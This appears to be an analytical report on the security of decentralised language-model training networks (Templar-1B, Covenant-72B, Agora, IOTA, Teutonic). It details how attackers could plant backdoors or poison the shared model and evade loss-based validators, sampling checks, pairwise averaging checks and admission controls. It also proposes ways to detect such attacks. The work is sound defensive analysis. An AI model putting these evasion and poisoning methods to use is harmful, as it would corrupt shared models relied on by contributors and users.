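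On average, 7.5 submitted updates per round were left out of the shared model. Lidin and colleagues say that Gauntlet filters out submissions that appear low-quality or dishonest, such as suspected copies, but they do not say how many of each it found. The excluded updates include honest ones that scored badly and may include acceptable ones shut out by the limit of 20, so the average does not measure how many were dishonest.

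### Scaling updates to a common size

Gauntlet's scoring alone would not stop model replacement. The 2025 paper on Gauntlet acknowledges that the scoring may not detect all malicious behavior, and that a contributor could send one bad update, such as a very large one, before its score falls. Both runs therefore scale updates before combining them.

Covenant-72B scales updates relative to their median norm. If this brings every update to about the median norm, an attacker gains nothing by multiplying an update by 100. The median also follows the size of honest updates as training proceeds, so nobody has to choose a cap in advance, a problem Sun and colleagues left open. Attackers can't move the median far unless they supply about half of the updates.

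Templar-1B scaled every update to length 1, added the updates together and kept only the sign of each entry in the total. Each weight then moved by the learning rate in the direction given by the corresponding sign. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling greatly reduced the effect of faulty or hostile contributors. In a simulation where all contributors cooperated, scaling did not slow training.

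However, a limit on an update's total length lets an attacker concentrate on a few weights. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and 14 honest contributors, who each spread their update evenly so that every entry is 0.01. Together they can contribute at most 0.14 to any one weight. An attacker who puts 0.15 on each of 25 chosen weights still has enough length left for small entries everywhere else. The attacker then decides which way those 25 weights move, even if all the honest contributors disagree.

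The loss test would probably miss this. In Templar-1B, the validator also reduced each update to its signs before testing it, which hid the unusual size of the 25 entries. If the other 9,975 had the same signs as an honest update, the update could earn a good score. The attack would be slow, because each weight moves by only one learning rate per round, and the system's compression of updates would complicate it. Lidin and colleagues did not test the attack. Covenant-72B's published formula leaves out the sign step.

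### Why a loss test can miss a backdoor

Suppose an attacker trains honestly on the assigned text and then adds a backdoor. The update has two parts, $\Delta_p = \Delta_{\text{train}} + \Delta_{\text{back}}$. For a small trial step, the score is approximately

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) \approx \beta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, D)\cdot\Delta_{\text{train}} + \beta\,\nabla L(\theta_t, D)\cdot\Delta_{\text{back}}$$

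The validator's sample $D$ is ordinary text. If the backdoor hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, the last term is close to zero and the attacker gets nearly the same score as an honest contributor.

A sample could contain the trigger by chance, but this would barely change the score. Suppose the trigger appears in one document in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on such documents by 5. The average loss would then rise by 0.000005. This would reduce a genuine improvement of 0.003 by less than 0.2%, too little to stand out among scores that vary widely from round to round.

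Comparing the update's effect on assigned and random text also fails to expose the backdoor, because the honest part of the update improves the model more on the assigned text and the backdoor has little effect on either sample. The attacker could make up for a small loss in score by training on extra text, as the better-rated contributor did in the simulation, and Bittensor would then pay the attacker for the work.

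Gauntlet also lets contributors choose extra training data, so someone could train on the assigned text plus several hundred poisoned documents without breaking any rule the validator can check.

An attacker whose poisoned update would score badly if tested can still exploit the gaps between tests. If 25 contributors are active and the validator tests five at random, each update has an 80% chance of escaping the loss test that round. The attacker could build up a high rating and then send a poisoned update of normal size. Even if the validator tested it, one bad result might not push a well-rated contributor out of the top 15.

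A backdoor might not have survived in either model. Other contributors' updates would have diluted it, and later training might have erased it. Covenant AI, the company behind the larger run, also fine-tuned its model offline on about 14.8 billion tokens. But Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor that barely changed the validation loss and survived further training, so a good loss curve is weak evidence of safety.

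Neither run's organisers reported testing for backdoors. They could do so by planting a harmless backdoor from one of their own accounts in a small run, then measuring the account's score and how well the backdoor works. Covenant AI has published intermediate versions of its model, which would help outsiders find when a suspected backdoor first appeared.

### Agora: checking the machine

Pluralis Research relied more on admission control for Agora. A service called the Authorizer checked that each applicant had at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a connection of 200 megabits per second with a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. It also checked that the applicant had authenticated and was running an unmodified copy of the software, and that other machines could reach the applicant's.

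Successful applicants received a digital credential signed by the Authorizer. Other machines in the network could verify it without contacting Pluralis each time, and could refuse connections from anyone who had not been admitted. Credentials expired after a short time, so Pluralis could remove a contributor by not renewing theirs.

The software check is meant to keep out people who might corrupt gradients or poison the model, but Avraham and colleagues do not describe a hardware-backed signature for it. Without one, a modified program could report the genuine version's fingerprint.

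The admission figures are a poor measure of how many people tried to cheat. Pluralis received more than 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of those addresses at least once. Of the rejections, 89% happened because the network was full. Outdated or modified software was one of several causes that together accounted for less than 0.5%.

Pluralis also limited what contributors could do once they had joined. It trained the model by itself for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, then admitted about 60 contributors at a time to the five middle stages. It kept four of its own machines at each of those stages, so contributors ran about three-quarters of the machines there.

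Most newcomers had to download an older copy of their stage, and their weights did not count in the average for the next 500 steps, which took almost seven hours at the run's usual speed. The delay was meant to stop old weights from disrupting training, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to join, interfere and leave quickly. Newcomers could still have passed false values to other stages during the last 100 of those steps, when they processed real training examples.

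After the delay, a contributor's weight in the average depended on how many examples it had processed. The contributor's own machine kept this count, so an attacker could overstate it unless Pluralis checked it against other records.

### IOTA: repeating a contributor's work

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from the company Macrocosmos for another part of Bittensor. It too splits the model into stages and lets anyone register. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns contributors to stages and decides when they combine their weights. Contributors run every stage, including the first and last, so unlike Agora's contributors, they read the training text and calculate the loss.

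A validator picks one contributor at random, repeats part of its training and compares the intermediate values with the contributor's. Contributors don't know when a validator is watching. They earn a fixed amount for each training example, so they gain nothing by changing the method. Contributors have less room to improve the training than they do under Gauntlet, but it is also harder for them to use unapproved data.

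Validators check a random sample of the work, so most of it goes unchecked if the network has few validators. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores size, so values a hundred times too large would still match perfectly, and the validator would catch them only by checking their size separately.

IOTA also checks the averaging step, which contributors do themselves. The orchestrator divides a stage's weights into as many sections as there are pairs of contributors, and gives each pair one section to average. With three contributors, A and B average one section, A and C another, and B and C the last. Both members of a pair should get the same answer, so a mismatch shows that one of them is wrong.

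With 50 contributors there are 1,225 pairs. If ten contributors are dishonest, both members are dishonest in 45 pairs, or 3.7%. Quinque and colleagues argue that contributors can't collude because each sees only its own assignments. But a person who owns all ten accounts sees the assignments of all ten, and could submit matching false averages for those 45 sections. Honest contributors would then download the false values, undiluted, as the new weights. Even pairs that average honestly would include any poisoned weights that someone uploaded.

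The design also includes an attribution method called CLASP. The orchestrator sends training examples along random routes through the stages and records the loss for each. A contributor whose examples have an unusually high average loss becomes a suspect. In a simulation with five stages of five contributors, the dishonest ones stood out clearly. However, Quinque and colleagues had assumed that each dishonest contributor raised the loss by 10%, and CLASP would not detect a backdoor that leaves ordinary loss unchanged. They left CLASP out of the planned first release.

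### Who controls an open network?

| System | Who may join | What gets checked | Who has special control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | Anyone | Effect on loss, use of assigned text, synchronisation | The validator with the largest stake |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone; eight B200 processors expected | Effect on loss, use of assigned text, synchronisation | The validator that selects updates |
| Agora's public run | Applicants who pass the Authorizer's checks | Hardware, connection, software and identity | Pluralis |
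| IOTA, as planned in 2025 | Anyone | Repeated samples of work, matching averages | The orchestrator |

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience used whitelists instead, so their organisers had to trust the people they chose. According to Lidin and colleagues, the two models scored 32.7% and 24.2% on MMLU, far below Covenant-72B. The scores show that a network can train a competent model without a whitelist, but not that openness improves a model, because the two whitelisted models were smaller and the runs differed in training text and method.

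Dropping the list shifted trust to the validator with the largest stake. Bittensor combines the scores of several validators to decide payments, but in Templar-1B this validator alone specified which updates to combine. It also told newcomers where to download the model. If dishonest, it could select updates from its own accounts or hand out a poisoned model. Contributors had little incentive to resist, because the synchronisation check penalised those whose weights differed from the validator's. Lidin and colleagues describe this arrangement as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

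Contributors also depend on whoever controls the payments. Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had suspended payments to the company's parts of the network and effectively controlled the three-person group that manages upgrades. Steeves, who had written the Gauntlet paper with Dare and four others, said the next day that he could not suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

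The dispute was about governance, and Dare did not allege that anyone had poisoned a model. It matters for security because honest contributors rely on the payments to cover expensive hardware. The price of TAO fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement, then partly recovered. If payments stop or lose much of their value, honest contributors may leave, while a saboteur with other funding can stay and supply a larger share of the updates.

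### Teutonic: replacing the whole model

Bittensor's Subnet 3, where Covenant AI used to operate, now hosts a competition called Teutonic. Contributors download the current best model, train it further on their own and submit the result. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the model's web page, says that a challenger wins only if it shows a statistically robust reduction in loss. It reports 2,163 contests and 203 winners between 2 June and 10 August 2026. *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*, an article from TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor, says that only the loss matters and that contributors may use any hardware or training method.

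A winning model replaces the old one completely, so the competition lacks the protection that averaging gives. An attacker who achieved a real improvement and added a backdoor would accomplish model replacement by winning, without having to scale up an update or outnumber other participants. The organisers also couldn't repeat the attacker's training, because the competition prescribes no training method.

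Tracing a backdoor, however, would be much easier than in a run that averages updates, because each new version comes from one winning account. If the organisers kept all 203 winning models and someone discovered the trigger, they could test a version from the middle of the sequence for the backdoor, then search the earlier or later half depending on the result. About eight tests would identify the account that introduced the backdoor, as long as it persisted once planted.
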